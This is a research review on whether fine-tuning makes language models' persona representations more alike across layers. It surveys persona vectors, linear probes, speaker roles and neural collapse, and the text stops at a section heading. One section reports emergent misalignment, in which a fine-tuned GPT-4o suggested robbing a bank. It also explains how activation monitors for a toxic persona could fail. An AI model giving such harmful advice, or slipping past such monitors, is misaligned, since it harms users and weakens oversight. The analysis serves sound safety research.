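# Does fine-tuning compress how language models represent personas and roles across their layers?

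## Personas, speaker roles and layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The same model can answer a question as a pirate, a doctor or the polite assistant that most chatbots present by default. Each of these personas produces measurable patterns in the numbers the network computes as it answers, and researchers have used these patterns to detect and change a model's persona. Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this shifts the patterns. It is an open question whether fine-tuning also makes the patterns of different personas more alike, and whether it does so more strongly in the network's later layers. One reason to suspect this is neural collapse, in which a trained classifier's representations of examples from the same class converge toward a single point.

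### Hidden states and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The second part, a small network that engineers call a multi-layer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately. In the usual design both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

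h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state (its vector after layer ℓ), a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) is what the perceptron adds. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. A 100-token answer therefore produces 4,800 hidden states. Layer 24 is halfway through the model, at a depth of 0.5.

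Through attention, a hidden state carries information about all the text before its token. The word "minutes" starts as the same vector in a pirate's answer and in a doctor's, but a few layers later the two hidden states differ because the preceding text differs. A persona can therefore show up in the hidden states of tokens unrelated to pirates or doctors.

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether hidden states contain a given piece of information. A researcher builds one by collecting hidden states from one layer, labeling them (say, "pirate" and "not pirate"), and fitting a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b for a hidden state h is positive for one label and negative for the other. The probe measures how far a hidden state lies along a single direction. It works as long as the gap between the two groups along that direction is large compared with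 the spread within each group. A monitor is a probe or similar detector that runs while a model is in use.

Models usually represent a persona along more than one direction. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish prompts with a persona instruction from prompts without one. They removed the direction it found, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This removed 18 to 23 directions at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, depending on the persona, and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover the persona in the Llama model with 63 to 79% accuracy, where chance is 50%, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is gone.

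### Fine-tuning, LoRA and post-training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting this text well requires the model to simulate the people and characters in it, and they call these simulated characters personas. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its weights until the assistant's replies match what they want. The open model OLMo-3-7B went through three post-training stages: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

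Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The term is broader than post-training. It covers most of post-training, but it also applies when a company trains a finished assistant on its own customer emails.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a learned correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it holds about 26 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold about 164,000, so LoRA trains well under 1% as many. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector to the hidden states whatever the input. This would shift all the personas equally at that layer and leave the distances between them unchanged. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's character a great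 deal without merging any personas.

The personas that fine-tuning acts on exist before the model is trained as an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from successive snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding directions from early snapshots to the finished assistant's hidden states could still change its behaviour.

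### Four meanings of "role" and "identity"

Moskvoretskii and colleagues observe that "persona" has no precise definition and that recent work uses it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". A short conversation helps to distinguish four things.

Suppose a cooking website runs a chatbot. In the system prompt, which comes at the start of every conversation, the operator tells the model to be a pirate ship's cook and to keep answers short. A visitor asks how long to boil an egg. The model looks the question up in a recipe database, which returns "soft yolk: 6 minutes", and replies that the egg needs six minutes in the pot, matey.

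The **persona** is the pirate cook, the character the model speaks as. Beckmann and Butlin use the word more narrowly, for a stable profile that can be recognised again and has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A pirate improvised for one answer might not qualify. A persona is also different from a character the model merely writes about. If the visitor had asked for a story about a pirate, the default assistant would have told it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found this difference inside Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. When they broke its hidden states into recurring directions, assigned personas shared many of these with the default assistant, while story-writing shared very few.

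The **default persona** is the character a model plays when nobody asks it to play another, such as a pirate. This character is a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) elicited it in *The Assistant Axis* by either leaving out the system prompt or using a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

The **speaker role** is the marked source of a piece of text. In the example, the operator's instruction is system text, the egg question is user text, the database entry is tool text and the reply is assistant text. Special markers in the input separate them. Speaker role and persona can vary independently, since a visitor who types in pirate slang is still the user. In ordinary chats, though, the two are hard to distinguish, because text with user markers also tends to look like a question. To avoid this problem, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wraps each passage of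 ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn, the four above and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Because the passages are the same for every role, a probe trained on these copies can tell the roles apart only by their markers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses the same method with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for validation, and places its probes at layer 20 of a Qwen model and layer 16 of a Gemma model.

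The **context** is the fixed text that comes before the visitors' changing questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and vary the context by swapping system prompts. Here the context includes both the pirate persona and the instruction to give short answers. If the operator asked for long answers instead, the context would change but the persona would stay the same.

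Published work uses "role" for both personas and speaker roles. The "role vectors" of Lu and colleagues represent personas, such as a jester or an oracle. The "role probes" in the work on prompt injection detect speaker roles.

### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is an average of hidden states. Lu and colleagues used a procedure that others have since adopted. With a language model's help, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 characters, asking the model to play that character. They then asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A second language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. This step would remove answers in which the model declined to play the character.

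What remains is averaging. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which builds vectors for traits such as empathy, averages first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one:

v(p, ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ h(ℓ, i, t)

In this formula, p is the persona, N is the number of answers kept, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and h(ℓ, i, t) is the hidden state of token t in that answer after layer ℓ. The result is one vector per layer, so in a model with 48 layers the pirate cook has 48 persona vectors.

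These raw averages have a lot in common because they all come from fluent answers to the same questions, so most researchers subtract a baseline. Lu and colleagues subtract the mean over all characters. *PersonaManifold* (2026) subtracts the hidden states the model produces with no persona. For a trait, researchers usually subtract the average under the opposite instruction, so the "evil" vector is the evil average minus the harmless one. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses both character and trait vectors, with 275 of the first and seven of the second from one model. Zhao and colleagues compare raw averages. In one of their experiments, every context's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the default's (1 means the same direction), yet those contexts led to visibly different behaviour after training, so high similarity between raw vectors is weak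 evidence that a model has stopped distinguishing two personas.

Persona vectors also change from layer to layer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares them across layers with averages over answers to 1,000 general questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the persona vectors changed sharply at layers where the general averages showed no significant change. A persona vector from one layer therefore can't be assumed to represent the same persona at another. Many studies, including *Persona Matters* (2026), use a single layer near the middle.

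### Which tokens go into the average

The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layer. An average over the whole answer mixes word choice, such as a pirate's "matey", with whatever the model represents about who is speaking. Zhao and colleagues put 10,000 web texts after each system prompt and record only the hidden state at the last input token, before the model writes anything. *PersonaManifold* uses the last token of the finished answer. Danilov and colleagues look at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I".

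The literature represents personas in several ways, which may not agree. Malik and ElSherief compared three options for a persona that uses emoji: the average over all input tokens, the last input token, and the average over the persona instruction alone. Averaging over all input tokens gave the strongest control over the model's emoji use, but they tested only this persona, at one layer.

Nadaf has the cleanest method for separating the speaker from the words. The model writes an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processes that answer twice, with a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless in one pass and careful in the other. The answer's tokens are identical in both passes, so any difference between their hidden states comes from the description of the speaker. The method still doesn't isolate persona completely, because the directions Nadaf found for recklessness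 overlapped with those for writing style by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than chance would produce.

A persona's vector also depends on the kind of text used to elicit the persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed one "evil" vector from character descriptions, another from dialogues and a third from stories. Adding any of them to the model's hidden states made it behave worse, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. Changing the language model that judged the answers made much less difference, and the resulting vectors had similarities of about 0.93 or more.

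Two studies of fine-tuning could therefore reach opposite results and both be correct. Training that makes every answer blander would move the answer averages closer together, even if the hidden state at the end of the prompt still distinguished the pirate persona from the doctor persona.

### Why the distances matter for safety

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

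How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that the team that discovered the effect found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on a broader set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Such rare behaviour is easy to miss when testing a model's answers, so its hidden states are an attractive second source of evidence. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's middle layer and linked it to a "toxic persona". The direction was active in all the misaligned models they examined, and pushing the original model's hidden states along it made that model misaligned.

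A monitor could watch for such a direction, but it would work only if the harmful persona stays far enough from the default one at the layer the monitor reads. If fine-tuning makes persona vectors more alike in later layers, a monitor that reads those layers may no longer be able to tell the two apart.

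## Neural collapse in classifiers and how it grows with depth

The main theoretical reason to think fine-tuning might merge personas comes from image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. An image classifier takes a picture and picks one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. As in a language model, a final matrix converts the last layer's vector into scores. In a classifier, there is one score per label.

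Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied these last-layer vectors in networks that kept training long after they stopped making mistakes on their training images. They trained 480 networks in a search over learning rates and examined the best one for each of 21 combinations of network design and image collection. The vectors repeatedly settled into the same simple geometric pattern, which they named neural collapse.

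### The four properties

Suppose there are K classes. Write h(i,k) for the last-layer vector of the i-th training example in class k, μ(k) for the average of these vectors within class k, and μ(G) for the average over all the examples. Two matrices describe how the vectors spread out:

Σ_W = average over i and k of (h(i,k) − μ(k)) (h(i,k) − μ(k))ᵀ

Σ_B = average over k of (μ(k) − μ(G)) (μ(k) − μ(G))ᵀ

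The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far vectors lie from the mean of their own class, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean. When all classes have the same number of examples, the two add up to the total covariance.

Papyan and colleagues' first finding was variability collapse: Σ_W shrinks toward zero, so that all the training pictures of cats end up at almost the same point. The size of Σ_W can mislead on its own, however. If a network halved all its vectors, Σ_W would fall to a quarter of its value, although the cats would be just as scattered relative to their distance from the trucks. Later researchers therefore usually report a ratio:

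NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but ignores directions in which the class means don't differ. The ratio therefore compares the spread within classes to the distance between classes, only along directions that separate the class means. *Neural Collapse*, a review of the theory (Kothapalli, 2022), uses this version. Some researchers use the simpler Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which counts the spread in every direction. The two measures can disagree if most of the variation among cats lies in directions that don't help tell cats from trucks.

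The class means also form a simplex. After one subtracts μ(G) from each of them, they approach the same length, and every pair approaches the same angle, which is the largest angle that K vectors can all make with one another. Its cosine is

cos(μ(k) − μ(G), μ(j) − μ(G)) = −1/(K−1) for every pair k ≠ j

No larger angle is possible. If K vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(K−1). With two classes the limit is −1, so the two class means point in opposite directions. With ten classes it is about −0.11, and with a thousand it is about −0.001, which is almost a right angle. The pattern requires every pair to have this cosine. An average near −1/(K−1) is weak evidence for it, because subtracting the overall mean from equally long vectors can produce that average by itself.

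The classifier comes to match the class means, which Papyan and colleagues call self-duality. The final matrix has one row w(k) for each class, and the score for class k is w(k)·h + b(k), where b(k) is a constant. By the end of training, each row points in the same direction as the centered mean of its class, and all rows have the same length.

As a result, the network's decisions reduce to a nearest-mean rule, in which it picks the class whose mean is closest to h. This follows from the other properties. The squared distance from h to μ(k) is

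‖h − μ(k)‖² = ‖h − μ(G)‖² − 2 (h − μ(G))·(μ(k) − μ(G)) + ‖μ(k) − μ(G)‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centered means are equally long. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. Since w(k) points along μ(k) − μ(G), that class also has the highest score, as long as the constants b(k) are equal.

Neural collapse merges the representations of examples only when they share a label, and it moves those of different labels as far apart as possible. It would merge the pirate and doctor personas only if training treated them as one class.

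### A worked case with three classes

Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and the centered class means have length 1. In a simplex they lie at

cats (1, 0), dogs (−1/2, √3/2), trucks (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any two of the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is −1/2, and the three add up to zero. The network's vectors may have hundreds of entries, but the three means lie in a plane, because K centered means span at most K−1 dimensions.

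Suppose that the examples of each class scatter around their mean with standard deviation s in both directions of the plane. The between-class covariance is then half the identity matrix, the within-class covariance is s² times the identity matrix, and the ratio NC1 is 4s²/3. Early in training, s might be 0.5, so the three clouds overlap at their edges and the ratio is 0.33. If further training reduces s to 0.05 without moving the triangle of means, each cloud shrinks almost to a dot and the ratio falls to 0.0033.

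Papyan and colleagues illustrated the process with three classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took snapshots of a VGG13 network after 2, 16, 65 and 350 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). Across the snapshots, the examples moved closer to their class means, the means moved to the corners of the triangle, and the rows of the classifier lined up with the means.

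### Why training favours a simplex

Developers usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The network computes p by raising e to the power of each label's score and dividing the correct label's result by the sum over all labels. Because p is always below 1, the loss never reaches zero. Even when the network labels every training picture correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others.

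Making the vectors and the classifier's rows longer can widen the gap. Weight decay limits this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the penalty grows as the vectors get longer. Arranging vectors of a given length better can still widen the gap.

The three-class example shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose each row of the classifier points along its class mean, and the length of the row times the length of the mean is 4. In the simplex, the correct score is 4 and the other two are −2, which gives a loss of about 0.005. If the cat and dog means are instead 60 degrees apart, with the truck mean 150 degrees from both, a picture at the cat mean still gets a score of 4 for "cat" but now gets 2 for "dog". The loss on trucks falls slightly, but the loss on cats and dogs rises far more, so the average loss rises to about 0.085, some 17 times as much, even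 though the vectors have the same lengths as before.

A different argument explains why the examples close in on their class means. Suppose we replace the last-layer vector of every cat with the average of all the cat vectors. For a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the vector, so the loss at the average vector is never higher than the average loss over the original vectors. The replacement also reduces the average squared length of the vectors, unless they were already identical. So if training penalizes squared length, any spread within a class adds to the penalty without reducing the average loss.

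Theorists have made these arguments exact in the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the earlier layers and lets training set each example's last-layer vector freely. Kothapalli describes a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2021) that the loss, with penalties on the weights and vectors, is lowest when the vectors and the classifier have collapsed. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, if the vectors have more entries than there are classes, every other point where the slope is zero has a direction in which the loss falls, so training is unlikely to get stuck at a worse arrangement. Ji and colleagues found that cross-entropy favours the same geometry in this model without weight decay, because lowering the loss pushes the classes toward the widest possible margins.

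The model's weakness is that it leaves out the pictures, so it predicts the same collapse for any set of pictures with the same labels. A real network has to compute each vector from pixels, and two very different photographs of cats may be hard to map to the same point.

### When collapse occurs

Papyan and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. They used equal numbers of examples per class, shrinking some of the image collections to do so. They applied weight decay and left the pictures unaltered during training, although developers often alter them to add variety. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for 350 on the other collections, continuing long after the networks had fitted nearly all the training labels.

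If one class is much larger than another, the classes no longer contribute equally to the loss, and even spacing is generally not the best arrangement. A simplex with K classes also needs at least K−1 dimensions, but next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible tokens, more than the vectors have dimensions.

The length of training matters because a network can fit its training labels long before neural collapse occurs. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, proved this for a class of deep networks and showed that the delay depends on the strength of weight decay. They use the delay to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples first and does well on new ones only much later. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off may therefore never see a collapse.

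Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that this happens in ordinary practice. They studied last-layer retraining, in which developers train a network and then replace its last layer with one fitted on fresh examples. This often makes the network more accurate on rare kinds of examples, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The researchers suspected that neural collapse was the reason. Training might pull all waterbirds toward a mean dominated by birds on water, and fresh examples would not have collapsed in this way.

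To test this, they fine-tuned four existing pretrained networks. Two were ResNet-50 image networks, one fine-tuned to classify birds and the other to recognise blond hair. The other two were copies of BERT-Base, an early transformer for text, one fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tracked the ratio NC1 throughout training and repeated each run with three random seeds.

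The ratio fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It had not approached zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on the training examples and on fresh examples were within a factor of ten of each other, but a real collapse on the training set should have made the two values differ much more. Hill and colleagues abandoned their hypothesis and found instead that last-layer retraining helps mainly when the fresh examples contain a better balance of common and rare cases.

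This experiment is closer to the fine-tuning of language models than the original work on neural collapse was, because it started from pretrained networks, two of which processed text. Three of the four data sets had classes of unequal size, which might explain the missing collapse there, but can't explain the result for the sentence task, whose three classes were balanced.

The choice of vectors may matter more. The team measured vectors with about 98,000 to 169,000 entries, so large that they had to estimate the ratio with random vectors. The vectors in the sentence task have 98,304 entries, exactly 128 times the 768 in a BERT-Base hidden state. The vectors therefore seem to contain the hidden states of every token in the text, while a BERT classifier normally uses a summary based on a single token. That summary could have collapsed further than the measurements suggest. Even so, the result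 shows that ordinary fine-tuning can leave plenty of variation within a class across the hidden states as a whole.

### Collapse from layer to layer

The original work covered only the last layer. Researchers soon began to measure whether later layers of a network collapse more than earlier ones.

In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) applied the nearest-mean rule at each layer, assigning every example to the class with the nearest mean at that layer. They counted how often this label differed from the network's final answer, and found that the disagreement shrank from layer to layer in ResNet image networks. They reported the same pattern in BERT models they had fine-tuned for ten epochs on four two-class language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive.

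This is early evidence from transformers and text, but it concerns only one of the four properties. The nearest-mean rule can work well while the examples are still widely scattered, as long as the class means are even further apart. The fall in disagreement therefore shows that the classes become easier to separate, but doesn't show that variation within them disappears.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured each property separately in three kinds of image network trained on five image datasets. In most cases, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off. The angles between the class means kept widening through the last layer. The last layers mostly moved the classes further apart and did little to gather each class more tightly.

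The one clear exception was CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, where training did not noticeably reduce the within-class ratio. Parker and colleagues described these measurements as largely noisy and did not explain them. Whether collapse grows with depth therefore depends on which property is measured. In their networks, comparing the middle with the end would have shown strong growth in the angles but little change in the spread.

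### The tunnel effect

If later layers keep only what the training labels require, probing them for anything else should work poorly. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found this in image classifiers in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023). They trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the network's own labels, and looked for the first layer at which the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, this was layer 7, and the remaining twelve layers added almost nothing to accuracy.

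They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. To see what the tunnel does, they computed each layer's numerical rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary appreciably. They counted directions at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest. In the tunnel of the VGG network, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Examples of the same class drew closer together while the class means moved apart, much as in neural collapse. The drop in rank appeared within the first 75 training steps, long before the network had fitted its training data.

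The researchers then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had never learned. In most of their experiments, these probes worked best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse in the layers that followed. Features that distinguish the new classes may be useless for the old labels, and the tunnel removes many of them.

The length of the tunnel depended on the task and the network. Training on fewer classes made it longer. In simple fully connected networks, the extractor stayed the same length when layers were added, so the tunnel grew by the number of added layers. In ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers, the tunnel began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 but only at layer 29 for CIFAR-100. ResNets add each layer's output to the existing vector, as transformers do. The rank of their representations fell less smoothly than in the VGG network, with a sharp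 rise near layer 29.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that the tunnel effect came from small, simple image datasets. They trained 64 image networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network, they compared how accurately probes identified unfamiliar classes at the second-to-last layer and at the best layer. They called a tunnel strong if the second-to-last layer kept less than 80% of the best accuracy, and negligible if it kept at least 95%. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none.

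The number of classes affected the tunnel most. Dividing 10,000 training pictures among 100 classes instead of 10 made the tunnel much weaker, while adding pictures per class had a relatively small effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the pictures during training raised average accuracy at the second-to-last layer from 64% to 78% of the best layer's. Sharper pictures also helped, but more layers made things worse. The second-to-last layer had 89% of the best layer's accuracy in a network with 11 layers and 69% in a similar one with 17.

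Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks that others had pretrained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks had weak ones. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that more diverse training data makes the extractor longer, until it takes up the whole network.

Harun and colleagues also disagreed with the earlier study about whether tunnels are interchangeable between tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained a network on one task and then another, and found that the tunnels from before and after the second task could be swapped. Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18, training it on 50 classes and then on 50 others. When they combined the extractor from the first task with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38%. The later layers had changed in a way specific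 to the new task, as one might expect if further training reshapes them.

All of this work on tunnels used images. If the revised hypothesis also held for text, the enormous variety of pretraining data would protect a language model's later layers from compression, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could remove some of that protection, though neither study tested this.

### A theorem about the number of layers

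"Deeper" can refer to a later layer within one network, as in the measurements above, or to a network with more layers in total. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved a theorem about the total number of layers. For classifiers with L layers that minimise cross-entropy or squared error plus weight decay, the last-layer vectors are approximately collapsed at the global optimum, where the loss is as low as possible. The approximation improves as L grows.

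The proof depends on the additive design that ResNets and transformers share. In the researchers' one-dimensional example, a network has to turn the number 1 into e, which is about 2.72. If each of L layers adds 1/L times its input to that input, the result approaches e as L grows. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is L × (1/L)² = 1/L. The penalty is 0.1 with 10 layers and 0.01 with 100, and it approaches zero as the change is split across more layers.

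The same applies to moving whole vectors. In a network with very many layers, the earlier layers can move each example to almost any point while adding almost nothing to the loss. Training can then set the last-layer vectors almost freely, as the unconstrained features model assumes. In that model, a collapsed arrangement has the lowest loss, so the best deep networks must also come close to one. The researchers estimate that the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L, so four times as many layers would halve it.

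The theorem assumes, among other things, that the classes are balanced and that identical inputs always have identical labels. A task like judging whether a review is positive can satisfy these assumptions, but pretraining on text can't, because the same words can have many continuations. The researchers write that one should not expect neural collapse there.

The strongest version also applies only to blocks whose perceptron has a single weight matrix, while ordinary transformers use at least two. In the one-dimensional example, two consecutive weights must multiply to 1/L, so each must be about 1/√L, and the sum of their squares no longer shrinks as layers are added. For blocks with two matrices, Súkeník and colleagues proved collapse only if the penalty on all layers but the last weakens as the network grows. With a constant penalty the result is false in general, and they give a data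 set for which the best network doesn't collapse.

The theorem gives little information about how collapse develops inside a network. As L grows, any fixed number of layers at the end also collapses at the optimum. This would cover the last five layers, for example, but not the last tenth or the last half, because those contain more layers as the network grows. The researchers leave open what happens across a fixed fraction of the layers, which matters most for the idea of a gradual merging with depth, such as from layer 24 to layer 48 of the Qwen model described earlier.

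Real training may also never reach a global optimum, so Súkeník and colleagues ran experiments with ordinary gradient descent. For the language test, they trained small transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The transformers had 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 or 34 layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. Each run lasted 5,000 epochs, with five random seeds per setting. The measures of collapse at the last layer generally improved with depth, as the theorem predicts.

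These transformers used the single-matrix design to which the strong version of the theorem applies. Some of the language runs were unstable, so the researchers reported only those that had converged. The experiment shows that a transformer can collapse on a text task with two labels, though it trained for 5,000 epochs, while Ben-Shaul and Dekel fine-tuned BERT for ten.

### Differences that survive a collapse

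In the theory, only the labels determine where the vectors end up, so two kinds of picture with the same label should become indistinguishable at the last layer, however different they look. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a ResNet-18 image network on only the five coarser labels.

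The network showed the usual signs of neural collapse. Its vectors gathered into five clusters, the within-class ratio fell toward zero, and the five class means approached a simplex. But within a single cluster, the researchers found two smaller ones. Airplane vectors were closer to each other than to dog vectors, even though airplanes and dogs shared a label.

To find out how much information remained, they split each cluster in two with an algorithm that groups nearby points without using the original labels. They trained a linear probe to recognise the resulting ten groups and tested it on new pictures, matching the groups to the true classes in whichever way gave the best score. The probe identified the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels from the start.

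This is possible because a probe can separate two groups whenever the gap between them is large compared with the spread within each. Suppose training shrinks everything inside the "airplane or dog" cluster to a hundredth of its former size. The gap between airplanes and dogs and the spread within each group both become a hundred times smaller, so a probe with weights a hundred times larger can separate them just as well as before. If the five cluster means stayed where they were, the ratio NC1 would fall by a factor of about 10,000.

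The ten groups appeared early, before the network had fully gathered the pictures into five clusters, and were still visible after 1,000 epochs. The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, randomly splitting each of the ten classes into two labels, for twenty in total. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, whereas an exact simplex would have placed all twenty equally far apart.

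The hidden structure survived in ResNet and DenseNet, two common image networks, but not in VGG, and some choices of learning rate and weight decay preserved it better than others. It was also weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. When the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100 using its 20 official groups of related classes as labels, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept buses, trains and pickup trucks distinct from the bicycles and motorcycles. When they formed the 20 groups at random instead, the network kept the original classes much further apart.

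## What counts as a class in a language model

Neural collapse merges examples that share a label, so its predictions depend on what the labels are. For an image classifier, people choose the labels in advance. A language model learns from plain text, and researchers have defined its classes in three main ways: as the token that comes next, as the set of tokens that could come next, and, after fine-tuning on a task, as the answer. These definitions lead to different predictions about which hidden states should merge.

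### The next token

A language model chooses among tokens much as a classifier chooses among labels. If the next token is the label, a class consists of all contexts followed by the same token. "Boil the" and "She dropped the" belong to one class if "egg" comes next in both. Complete collapse would give both contexts the same hidden state at the last layer.

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) tested how far language models move toward neural collapse. They listed four conditions under which classifiers normally collapse, and ordinary text meets none of them.

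The most obvious problem is the size of the vocabulary. The widest models in the study had hidden states of 1,024 numbers, which can fit a simplex of at most 1,025 class means, but the training text contained 29,233 different tokens. Class sizes also varied widely, with an average of about 16,000 examples per token and a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

A more fundamental obstacle is that different tokens can follow the same context. More than half of the training stories began with "Once upon a time", and a comma came next in only about three quarters of those. A model computes the same hidden state for the phrase whatever comes next, so that state belongs to the comma's class in most of these stories and to another token's class in the rest. If both classes shrank to single points, the two points would have to coincide, and the model could no longer tell these tokens apart in any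 sentence.

Ambiguity also keeps the loss above zero. If the other quarter of the stories all continued with the same token, the best possible prediction would be 75% for the comma and 25% for that token, with an average loss of about 0.56. Developers also typically train language models for only a few epochs, which is short by comparison.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from a vocabulary of about 1,500 words a child might use. The models had 1 to 12 layers and hidden states of 64 to 1,024 numbers, and most trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs. The researchers measured only the last layer.

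The models came closer to some of the four properties of neural collapse as they grew and trained longer. The spread within classes fell relative to the distance between classes, and it fell more with width than with depth. The final matrix's predictions agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. The class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, which is the closest substitute for a simplex when there are too many classes to form one. But the angles between pairs of means became less equal in larger models, and the rows of the final matrix didn't align with the class means.

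These trends accompanied better predictions on new text. To check whether size alone explained this, the researchers compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new text. Within-class spread accounted for 19%, which was barely statistically significant.

Wu and Papyan's measure of spread depends on the length of a model's vectors. It divides the variance within two classes by the fourth power of the distance between their means, where the standard measure uses the square. If a model doubled the length of all its vectors, the standard ratio would stay the same, but theirs would fall to a quarter. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same choice produced a false result in an earlier version of that work. Spread within groups of tokens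 had seemed to fall 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model of one family, but longer vectors alone accounted for a factor of 64. With the standard measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's class means also grew longer in wider models, so their measure probably exaggerates how much the classes tightened.

### The set of possible next tokens

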